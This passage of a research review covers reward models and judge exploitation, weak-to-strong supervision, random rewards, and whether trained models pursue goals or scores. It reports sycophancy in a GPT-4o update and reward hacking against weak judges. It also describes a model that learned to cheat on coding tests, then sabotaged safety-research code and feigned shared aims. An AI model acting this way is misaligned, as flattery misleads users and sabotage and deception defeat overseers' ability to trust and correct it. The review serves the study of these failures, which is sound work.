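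*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge with 8 billion parameters was very accurate on a fixed set of answers, but gave nearly the same score to all four answers in each group the researchers examined. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters gave more varied scores and trained the best policy. The researchers examined only eight groups for each judge. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard test, was a poor guide to which reward model would train the better policy. Accuracy on requests close to those used in training was a better guide.

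High test scores for very small judges call for some caution. In Sarah Pan's *Tiny Reward Models* (2025), judges with 400 million parameters scored 91 per cent on reasoning, matching a 70-billion-parameter model. They scored slightly lower than the larger model on safety (89 per cent against 93) and much lower on chat (79 against 90). Each small judge was specialised for one category and compared both answers side by side, which the official test does not allow. Pan did not use the judges to train policies.

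*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that the more accurate of two types of judge usually trained worse policies. The judges compared short stories. *Answer-Only* judges named the better story immediately, while *Thinking* judges wrote out their reasoning first. Both types learned from the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator, which had learned from Reddit votes. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the Thinking judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often.

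The researchers then used each judge to train a policy. The judge compared pairs of new stories from the policy, and the researchers made the policy more likely to write the winners. The gold evaluator rated the policies in Elo points, which are also used to rate chess players. The policy trained with the Answer-Only judge reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Its average lead across all eight was 126 points, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. The lead was clearly above zero in five of the eight.

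A separate test compared versions of one 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge from different stages of its training. An earlier version with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3 per cent. These judges only picked a winner, without giving scores, so the compressed scores that Razin and colleagues described cannot explain the result. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Thinking judges may learn reasoning that works for human stories but fails on a policy's stories as they become more unusual.

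The two types of judge also differed in training method, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold evaluator was an Answer-Only model from the same family as the judges, and may have shared some of the Answer-Only judges' preferences. When another model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it chose the Answer-Only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94 per cent of that policy's stories opened with the same line. The gold evaluator compared only two stories at a time, so it could not detect repetition across hundreds of them.

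### Does a larger policy exploit its judge more?

Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a reward model of only 12 million. Both policies reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimise faster. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training. The results were similar with a reward model of 3 billion parameters. The researchers cautioned that they had tried only two policy sizes, and that neither policy was capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

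In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty reward formulas for simulated tasks such as driving, managing an epidemic and giving insulin. With five of them, the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four cases the fall was sudden.

Researchers trained an agent to control cars joining a motorway. They wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it joins, all ten travel at 20 metres a second. If it waits, nine travel at 25 and one at zero, which raises the average to 22.5. Small networks let cars join, while larger ones learned to keep them waiting.

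More capable agents did not always do worse on the true objective. In an Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so they earned more real points too. Pan and colleagues trained their agents from scratch, so the smaller ones may have been unable to learn the exploit. Both of Gao's policies could already write fluently, which may partly explain why the two studies' results differ.

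Some methods train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Under these methods, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion, according to the literature summary in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which may explain the difference. A larger policy may be better at finding an evaluator's mistakes, but also at learning what the preferences were about.

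Raychev and colleagues saw signs of both in 2026. They trained policies of four sizes for about 460 steps each, using judges that had 4 billion parameters.

| Policy size (parameters) | Peak gold rating with a Thinking judge | Lead of the Answer-Only policy at the peak (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | near the end | −35 |
| 1.7 billion | near the end | 113 |
| 4 billion | around step 320 | 135 |
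| 8 billion | around step 130 | 302 |

With the Answer-Only judge, larger policies earned higher ratings. The largest, twice the size of its judge, reached the highest peak of any combination in the study. With the Thinking judge, the largest of the four policies also peaked highest, but then declined while the two smallest were still improving. It may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, though the researchers say the ratings are not enough to establish that. Larger Answer-Only judges also trained a 4-billion-parameter policy better, with gains continuing up to a judge size of 14 billion parameters.

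*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found no effect of policy size. The researchers trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with a judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three leading models reviewed criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. With a weak judge and a policy of 7 billion parameters, the panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the new medical credits early in training and 65 per cent at the end. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rejection rate also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points. With a stronger judge, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter policy stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

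Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Even the strong judge could not make up for gaps in the list. Models that used the list ranked the trained policy above the original, but models that judged answers without it ranked the original higher. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate and less concise.

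Kenton and colleagues argued in 2026 that exploitation of a judge "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether the judge's own quality matters more than its lead over the policy. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics with judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. One judge with 7 billion parameters accepted a solution that was correct until it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

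The weakest judges failed badly. A policy with 0.5 billion parameters began with 33 per cent of its answers correct. After 150 steps with a 1-billion-parameter judge, the judge accepted all the policy's answers, but only 2 per cent were correct. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 47 to 58 per cent and accuracy stayed at 33 per cent.

Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less deeply (a correlation of −0.69). The correlation between a judge's lead over the policy and how deeply it was fooled was weaker (−0.30) and could have been chance. In one comparison planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations reliably. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it could solve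 about as many problems as the policy could.

In Wang's experiments, the judge was at least roughly as capable as the policy, so they are weak evidence about a policy far more capable than its judge. Gao's experiment with a 12-million-parameter reward model and a policy 500 times its size comes closer to that situation.

### Thumbs-up as a reward

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week. The update's training reward included a sign of approval, and the resulting model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

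OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model's reward combined several signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

A reward signal can stop determining which answer training favours even if no one removes it. In an invented example, the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a share w of the total and the main signal makes up the rest, the frank answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4w. The frank answer scores higher as long as w is below about 0.43. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, although the main signal still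 scores the frank one 0.3 points higher.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and it did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured approval, much as the new reward did.

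A thumbs-up closely resembles the smile in Hibbard's 2001 proposal. The users who pressed the button were real and presumably pleased, so the signal was closer to Yudkowsky's later example of real people with their faces wired into smiles than to his counterfeit molecular faces. GPT-4o could probably have explained why flattery is bad for people, but getting a thumbs-up did not depend on applying that knowledge.

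OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases based on testers' misgivings, even when the measured results looked good.

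## What a strong model learns from a weak supervisor, 2023 to 2026

A weak judge can also label examples for a stronger model, which then learns to predict the labels rather than search for answers that score well. If it predicted them perfectly, it would make the same mistakes as the judge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI found that the stronger model usually ends up better than the judge. They used a small model in place of a human judge to study how people could supervise models that know more than people do.

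They began by fine-tuning the small model on correct answers to some task. This weak supervisor then labelled new examples, and a large pretrained model, the student, learned from those labels alone. Another copy of the large model learned from correct answers, and its accuracy served as a ceiling. The share of the performance gap recovered is

(student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled photographs with 56.6 per cent accuracy. A student pretrained only on unlabelled images reached 60.7 per cent using AlexNet's labels and 63.7 per cent using correct ones. It therefore recovered 4.1 of the 7.1 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels, or about 58 per cent of the gap. A larger student was more accurate, reaching 64.2 per cent with AlexNet's labels, but it recovered only 42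 per cent of its gap because it could reach 74.9 per cent with correct ones.

### Language tasks, chess and reward models

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered by plain training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students |
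| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% with some supervisors close to the student's size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

On the language tasks, which were yes-or-no questions about subjects such as ethics, common sense and the mood of a text, larger students recovered a larger share of the gap. In chess the share fell as students grew, and some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Training in stages helped in chess, with the smallest model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next. The same method helped only a little on language tasks and not at all with preferences.

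The third task, ordinary reward modelling, is the closest to how developers train chatbots, and it had the worst results. Results improved by 10 to 20 percentage points when the student was first trained to predict the text of the conversations, without being shown which answers people preferred. Burns and colleagues could not explain why reward modelling was so much harder than the language tasks. They also did not train a policy against the reward models, so they did not test how well the models resist overoptimisation.

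### Early stopping and the confidence loss

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once, because it had started to learn the supervisor's mistakes. In the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap than training to the end. But finding the peak requires correct answers, which nobody would have for a task beyond human ability. Stopping when the student best matched a held-out set of weak labels needs no correct answers, but it recovered about 10 points less than stopping at the peak.

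Burns and colleagues also changed what the student was aiming at. Their *confidence loss* mixes the supervisor's label with the student's own verdict, rounded to yes (1) or no (0):

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's verdict

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30 per cent chance of being true and the student gives it 80 per cent. Training on the supervisor's estimate alone pulls the student towards 0.3. The alternative is to mix that estimate with the student's own answer, rounded to 1 and given weight α. With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student still rates the statement as likely to be true. α rose gradually from zero during training, which gave the supervisor more influence at the start.

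With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent, but it made small students slightly worse. Using it requires knowing roughly how many answers should be "yes", which is practical only when there are few possible answers. It also makes a student that is confidently wrong more confident in its wrong answers.

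### How labels can point to a concept

Burns and colleagues suggested that a student can surpass its supervisor because it already has the relevant concept from pretraining, so the labels only have to bring it out. They tested this with *linear probes*, which try to read an answer from a weighted sum of a model's internal activity. On a selection of language tasks, probes trained on correct answers were right 72 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels made the correct answer easier to find inside it, raising the accuracy of such probes to 78 per cent, close to the 82 per cent that full training on correct answers achieved.

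Awano and Suzuki (2026) give a mathematical version of this idea in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They represent a question and its answer as a list of d numbers, x, and the true reward as a sum over K tasks:

r*(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x)

Each θ is a direction in a space of d dimensions, and θ·x measures how far x extends in that direction. Learning a task means finding its θ. Pretraining has already narrowed the student's search to a smaller space of s dimensions that contains this θ, but the student still has to find θ within it. The supervisor has almost the right direction, but only for this one task.

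Each neuron in the student has a direction of its own, w. Its alignment with the target, z = θ·w, is 1 when the two match. In a space of s dimensions, a random direction typically has an alignment of about 1/√s. With the supervisor's labels, each training step multiplies the alignment by a roughly constant factor:

z(next) ≈ (1 + c) × z(now)

Let s = 100, d = 10,000 and c = 0.01. A neuron that starts at 1/√s = 0.1 reaches 0.5 in about 160 steps. In ordinary training on a hard task, the neuron's value z grows much more slowly at first, for example by c × z³ a step. Without pretraining, it would also start lower, at 1/√d = 0.01, and would need about 500,000 steps. Starting at 0.1 would cut this to about 4,800. The rest of the improvement comes from a mathematical transformation that Awano and Suzuki apply to the supervisor's labels.

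The number of examples the student needs grows roughly as s^(3/2), which is 1,000 here. For a method that draws examples evenly from the whole space, the number grows at least in proportion to d, which is 10,000.

The proof assumes that the inputs follow a bell curve, that the reward for the target task is the same for x and −x, and that the student's neurons are already sorted by task. It also assumes that nearly all the training examples come from the small space and that the supervisor is already close to the right direction. It covers only the first layer of a two-layer network.

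More importantly, the theory does not explain how a student can beat its supervisor at the supervisor's own task, because the alignment error it guarantees for the student cannot fall below the supervisor's. It proves only that the student learns the new task while keeping other abilities that the supervisor never had. In a simulation, neurons for the target task that met the theory's conditions reached an alignment of about 0.95, while neurons for another task kept an alignment near 1 with their own direction. Ordinary fine-tuning pulled this second group towards the target, so the student was losing its ability to do the other task.

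In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of copies of the Pythia and OLMo language models, saved at different points in pretraining. Copies began to surpass their supervisors only later in pretraining, and the change was fairly sharp. Copies that represented concepts more as simple directions, as Awano and Suzuki assume, also tended to be more successful. In the theory of Yao and colleagues, a student that starts at random fails even with correct labels, but one that starts close enough to the target improves until the supervisor's bias stops it.

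### Mistakes the student cannot copy

A student can also beat its supervisor by failing to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) proved in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this can happen even when the two models are equally powerful and the student's training isn't stopped early. In their simplest case, both models predict a number from a weighted sum of features. A student with limited labels cannot learn every weight, and it can lose more of the supervisor's noise than of the useful signal.

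Suppose one feature should contribute 1.0 to a prediction and another 0.1, but the supervisor, misled by noise, uses 1.1 and 0.6.

| What the student learns | Its two contributions | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature (too few labels) | 0 and 0 | 1.01 |
| Only the stronger feature | 1.1 and 0 | 0.02 |
| Both features (too many labels) | 1.1 and 0.6 | 0.26 |

The supervisor's error is 0.26, so the student beats it only in the middle row. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues that found a similar pattern in language models, where too many labels from a weaker teacher removed the student's advantage.

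This explanation depends on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose 30 per cent of labels are wrong at random. In a group of 11 similar questions with the same answer, the majority label will be right about 92 per cent of the time, so a student that learns the general pattern will be more accurate than its labels. But if the supervisor gets all the longest questions wrong, a student can learn to get them wrong as easily as it learns the task. Burns and colleagues constructed both kinds of label with the same overall accuracy. Students trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout training, while those trained on labels that were wrong for long questions quickly learned to make the same errors.

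In their ordinary experiments, Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. They also tested what happens when copying is easy, by adding the supervisor's verdict to each question in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Plain training then recovered about 0.2 per cent of the gap, down from roughly 20 per cent, and training with the confidence loss recovered about 5 per cent, down from 80 per cent.

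This is a serious limitation if the supervisors are people. Language models learn from human writing and may become very good at predicting human mistakes, so a student could learn what people would say about an answer instead of whether the answer is right. Cannell's matching proposal for the brain could fail in the same way.

### Misleading backgrounds and unfamiliar preferences

Some systematic errors come from the data. In photographs, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak supervisor may rely partly on the background. Liu, Dong and Lei studied such cases in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025, accepted at ICLR 2026). They assume the stronger model separates the animal from its background better than the supervisor does.

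The outcome depends on the share of unusual pictures, such as cows in deserts, in the supervisor's training data and in the pictures it labels for the student. If the two shares match, the student always beats its supervisor once it has enough labels. If they differ, the student can fail to do so even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the squared difference grows. If 10 per cent of the supervisor's training pictures were unusual, giving the student an even mix of usual and unusual pictures could therefore reduce its advantage. Liu and colleagues got better results by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, which does not require anyone to identify the unusual pictures.

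Reward models can also fail when the preference data changes. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter students on preference labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They then tested each student on other datasets that covered the same general kind of preference, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, but had different questions, answer styles and raters. One student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on familiar data but by only 0.52 on another dataset.

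Another student, trained with the confidence loss, recovered 1,537.5 per cent of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling on familiar data, but did slightly worse than its supervisor on a different dataset. The percentage is so large mostly because that gap is tiny. A student 1.23 points above its supervisor would get this figure if the ceiling were 0.08 points above the supervisor.

Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels replaces broadly useful features from pretraining with ones specific to the training collection. They added a penalty for large changes to the student's internal activity, which gave the best or joint-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. Even with the penalty, one student did 2.61 points worse than its supervisor on an unfamiliar collection.

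### Choosing a supervisor and knowing when to trust it

If students copy only some of their supervisor's mistakes, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one. Li and Cai (2026) proved this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for students that learn linearly. In the simplest case, the student's error is the error it would have with correct labels plus the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent.

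In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures would fit a student that has an error of 2 with correct labels and a supervisor whose error has two parts, 4 and 1. The student copies only the part it can represent, so its error is 2 + 1 = 3 if it cannot represent the large part and 2 + 4 = 6 if it cannot represent the small one. By the same reasoning, a more accurate supervisor with an error of 3 would give the student an error of 2 + 3 = 5 if the student could copy all of that error. The student would then do worse than it did with the less accurate supervisor in the first situation.

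Even unlimited unlabelled data may not show which supervisor to choose. Li and Cai constructed two situations that have the same inputs and the same predictions from each of two supervisors. In one, the student should give the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 and the second 3/8, and in the other the reverse. The student needs some correct labels to tell the two situations apart. The proofs do not cover ordinary fine-tuning of a large language model, because it is not linear.

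Another approach is to judge each label separately. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a weak teacher's internal activity whether the teacher's answer was right. They trained it on questions with known answers, then used it to select the most trustworthy labels on related tests. A teacher with 1 billion parameters answered 43.1 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly. The results for a student with 13 billion parameters follow.

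| Student's training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% |
| Most trusted weak labels | 80.9% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure how much a student improves on its own accuracy before training. Randomly chosen labels produced 12 per cent of the improvement that correct labels did, and trusted labels produced 96 per cent. Burns and colleagues measure from the supervisor's accuracy instead. On their measure, the student here would have recovered 81 per cent of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels before receiving any training. A high share can therefore partly reflect what a student could already do. Burns and colleagues had also found that, on many language tasks, giving their largest models five solved examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them.

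The trust network became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also needs some correct labels to begin with.

A weak model's training can be useful even when its answers are not. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) worked with a student that scored 56.7 per cent on a mathematics competition and a smaller teacher that had reached 51.3 per cent through reinforcement learning. As they report in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, copying the teacher dragged the student down to about 50 per cent. They then rewarded the student only for what reinforcement learning had changed in the teacher:

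reward = log(probability after training) − log(probability before training)

If training had doubled the teacher's probability of taking some step, the student received a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, for that step, however likely the teacher was to take it. This removed many of the teacher's old limitations from the signal, and the student's score rose to 63.1 per cent.

### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems with rewards unrelated to whether the answers were right. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on a newer test.

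Random rewards should have no consistent effect, because training is as likely to strengthen an answer as to weaken it. Shao and colleagues suspected that they had one because of clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a probability. If the limit is 20 per cent, a step with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. A step with a probability of 0.85 could rise to 1.02, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so the limit doesn't restrict its rise. Clipping may therefore favour whatever the model already does often, and Qwen often reasoned by writing code, which suited these problems.

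Others suspected that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also argues that Qwen's starting score was probably too low because the test's format did not suit it, so some of the gain may have come from learning the format. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), however, found that none of the training data used in its experiments was among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. According to *Checking the Checkers*, another explanation is that stronger models benefit more, and some models outside the Qwen family have also improved with random rewards.

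Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, so memorisation of the test cannot fully explain their results. They took two saved copies of an OLMo model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after training moved to more selective, task-focused data. Both copies trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of responses.

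| Source of the responses | Copy in training | Starting score | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later copy improved more even on the earlier copy's responses, so the difference must lie in the learner. The best scores warrant some caution, because picking the best of 16 runs requires correct answers, and the average gains were much smaller.

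In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random strings of text and kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Random rewards then raised another copy's accuracy from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. The instruction seems to have triggered mathematical habits that some of the random updates happened to strengthen.

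A large improvement after training may therefore come from the reward bringing out something the model had already learned. It does not show that the reward taught the ability, or even contained any information about the task. This effect has limits. The earliest OLMo copies hardly improved even with correct rewards, and on a test that Qwen could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random rewards also cannot determine which ability comes out. If a model understands both what is true and what people like to hear, training it to prefer the truth requires a reward that distinguishes the two.

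## Whether trained models pursue the concept or the score, 2022 to 2026

A model trained on a reward that separates truth from flattery may learn to pursue truthfulness, or it may learn to pursue the reward itself. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that reward shapes a system without necessarily becoming its goal. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. For example, a reward optimizer that had been rewarded for eating pizza would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward some other way.

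The argument depends on what reward does in *policy-gradient* training, a common way to train language models. In the simplest version, the system takes an action, receives a reward r, and changes each of its parameters θ by

Δθ = α × r × ∂log π(action)/∂θ

Here π(action) is the probability the system gave to that action, and α is the learning rate. The last factor measures how much a small increase in θ would raise the logarithm of that probability. A positive reward r makes the action more likely and strengthens the internal processing that led to it. But r only sets the size and direction of the change. The network does not receive r as an input and may never represent it.

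In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the claim to this kind of training. An agent that chooses between plans by predicting its own future reward does pursue reward.

### What goes wrong if smiles earn reward?

Also in 2022, Turner asked other researchers what exactly would go wrong with a simpler version of Hibbard's proposal. In this version, someone watches an AI agent through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever the agent makes them smile. Training continues until the agent is generally intelligent.

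The possible answers differ in what the agent ends up valuing. Agents with these different values could all tell the same jokes during training, but they would act differently once they had more power.

| What the agent values | Would it wire people's faces into smiles? | Would it press the button itself? |
|---|---|---|
| People's happiness | No | No |
| Smiles | Yes | No |
| The reward | Only if that got the button pressed | Yes |
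| Something else that predicted reward, such as telling jokes | No | No |

Turner's guess was closest to the last row. In line with shard theory, Turner expected the agent to learn a collection of habits, such as telling a joke when a person is near, rather than a single desire for smiles or reward. Turner was unsure what such an agent would eventually do and suspected that other researchers were too confident.

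One critic replied that training favours compact solutions, and that a long list of habits takes more parameters to store than a general ability to plan combined with a few simple goals. The critic therefore expected the goals to replace the habits, and guessed that even human values come from only a few dozen simple proxies. Another participant thought this would happen only if training covered a great many tasks, because an agent that learns only how to get smiles gains little from a general ability to plan.

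A third participant suggested that old habits could resist replacement. The agent starts learning long before it understands where its rewards come from, so it first relies on things that happen earlier in the causal chain. Once a habit has a good record, the agent might give it up for something that worked ten times as well, but not for something only 1.1 times as good. The participant doubted that this would protect an agent that could think strategically about its own habits.

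Others pointed out that a language model has already learned from its training text that pressing a reward button produces reward. Turner answered that a model can represent this fact without being motivated by it. People know their brains have reward circuits, but most do not primarily care about stimulating them.

Byrnes expects the outcome to depend on how long and how closely the evaluator keeps correcting the learner. If correction continues in every situation the learner explores, its learned values increasingly match what the evaluator scores highly, even when the evaluator is wrong. Stopping correction early avoids that problem, but the learner keeps any misunderstandings it already has.

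Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent's learned value is 5 for jokes and 0 for pressing the button. It then presses the button by accident and gets a reward of 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the button's value passes that of jokes at the seventh press, when it reaches 10 × (1 − 0.9⁷), or about 5.2. If the developers had switched off learning before the first press, the button's value would have stayed at 0.

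What the learner tries matters for the same reason. People who have never taken an addictive drug have not learned to value its effects, and if they understand addiction, they can decide never to start. An agent with enough foresight might likewise avoid experiences that would change its values.

### Running past the coin

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported an early demonstration that an agent can learn a goal its designers never rewarded. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

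The agent had received reward only for reaching the coin, but running right had always led there. In the new levels, it kept its skill but did not pursue the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to get it. Training can therefore correct this kind of error if it includes cases where following the usual predictor of the goal, here running right, does not lead to the goal.

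Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem on a much larger scale. They trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that what the agents went on to pursue depended partly on salient features of the environment.

The *Price equation* from evolutionary biology shows how training can spread a trait that earns nothing by itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In its simplest form,

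change in how common the trait is = Cov(w, z)

where w is the factor by which training multiplies an action's probability, and z is 1 if the action shows the trait and 0 if it does not. Suppose an agent is equally likely to take any of four routes, and training multiplies their probabilities by 1.5, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.5. If the first and third routes run to the right, the share of rightward runs rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The equation does not depend on why those routes did well.

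*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* ran simulations in which reward depended only on the quality of an action, and varied how closely a separate trait correlated with quality. Traits spread when they tended to accompany good actions and declined when they accompanied bad ones, very nearly as the equation predicted. A trait that no action showed at the start could not spread.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

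Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model has many abstract concepts before it receives any reward, and rewarding an action can also reinforce one of those concepts. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment that seems to show this. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program quit early with the code that signals success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they were open to such cheats.

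As expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it began to behave worse in tests unrelated to the coding tasks. It cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

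The researchers then repeated the coding training, but told the model in one added line of instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of tasks, but its broader misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This method is called *inoculation prompting*.

The reward was the same whether cheating was forbidden or permitted, and the cheating was nearly the same too, but it implied different things about the model. In the text that a model learns from, people who secretly cheat on their work tend to be dishonest in other ways too. Rewarding forbidden cheating may therefore strengthen the model's broad picture of itself as an agent that breaks rules and deceives people. Permitted cheating is more like bluffing in a card game, from which we can infer little about a player's honesty elsewhere.

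If this explanation is right, a grader that checked only whether tests passed rewarded an abstract concept it could not detect, because the learner already had the concept and connected it with the rewarded acts. The same process could in principle reward a good concept. But the explanation is inferred from behaviour, and the researchers had deliberately made it easy for the learner to discover how to cheat. Inoculation is also not a complete solution. Jan Dubiński and colleagues argued in 2026 that such methods can hide misconduct that particular contexts still trigger.

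### Setting the grader against everyone else

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, which is cheating to get a high score, from reward-seeking, which is thinking about the score. A simulated boat that earned points by spinning in circles instead of finishing its race was hacking its reward, although it had no concept of a reward. A language model that leaves a programming test alone only because a grader might notice tampering is seeking reward without hacking it.

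A model that pursues the score is hard to detect because it behaves like an honest one as long as the grader rewards honesty. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides. One copy learned that the automatic grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, they will write in different styles.

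The documents described only what the grader and users liked, not how any AI had behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise an explicit conflict between grader and users as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and chose the users' style.

The documents also had to set the grader's wishes against someone else's. In early trials they described the wishes of only one authority, and the models inferred that the others would agree. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, and concluded that the leadership would want the law obeyed.

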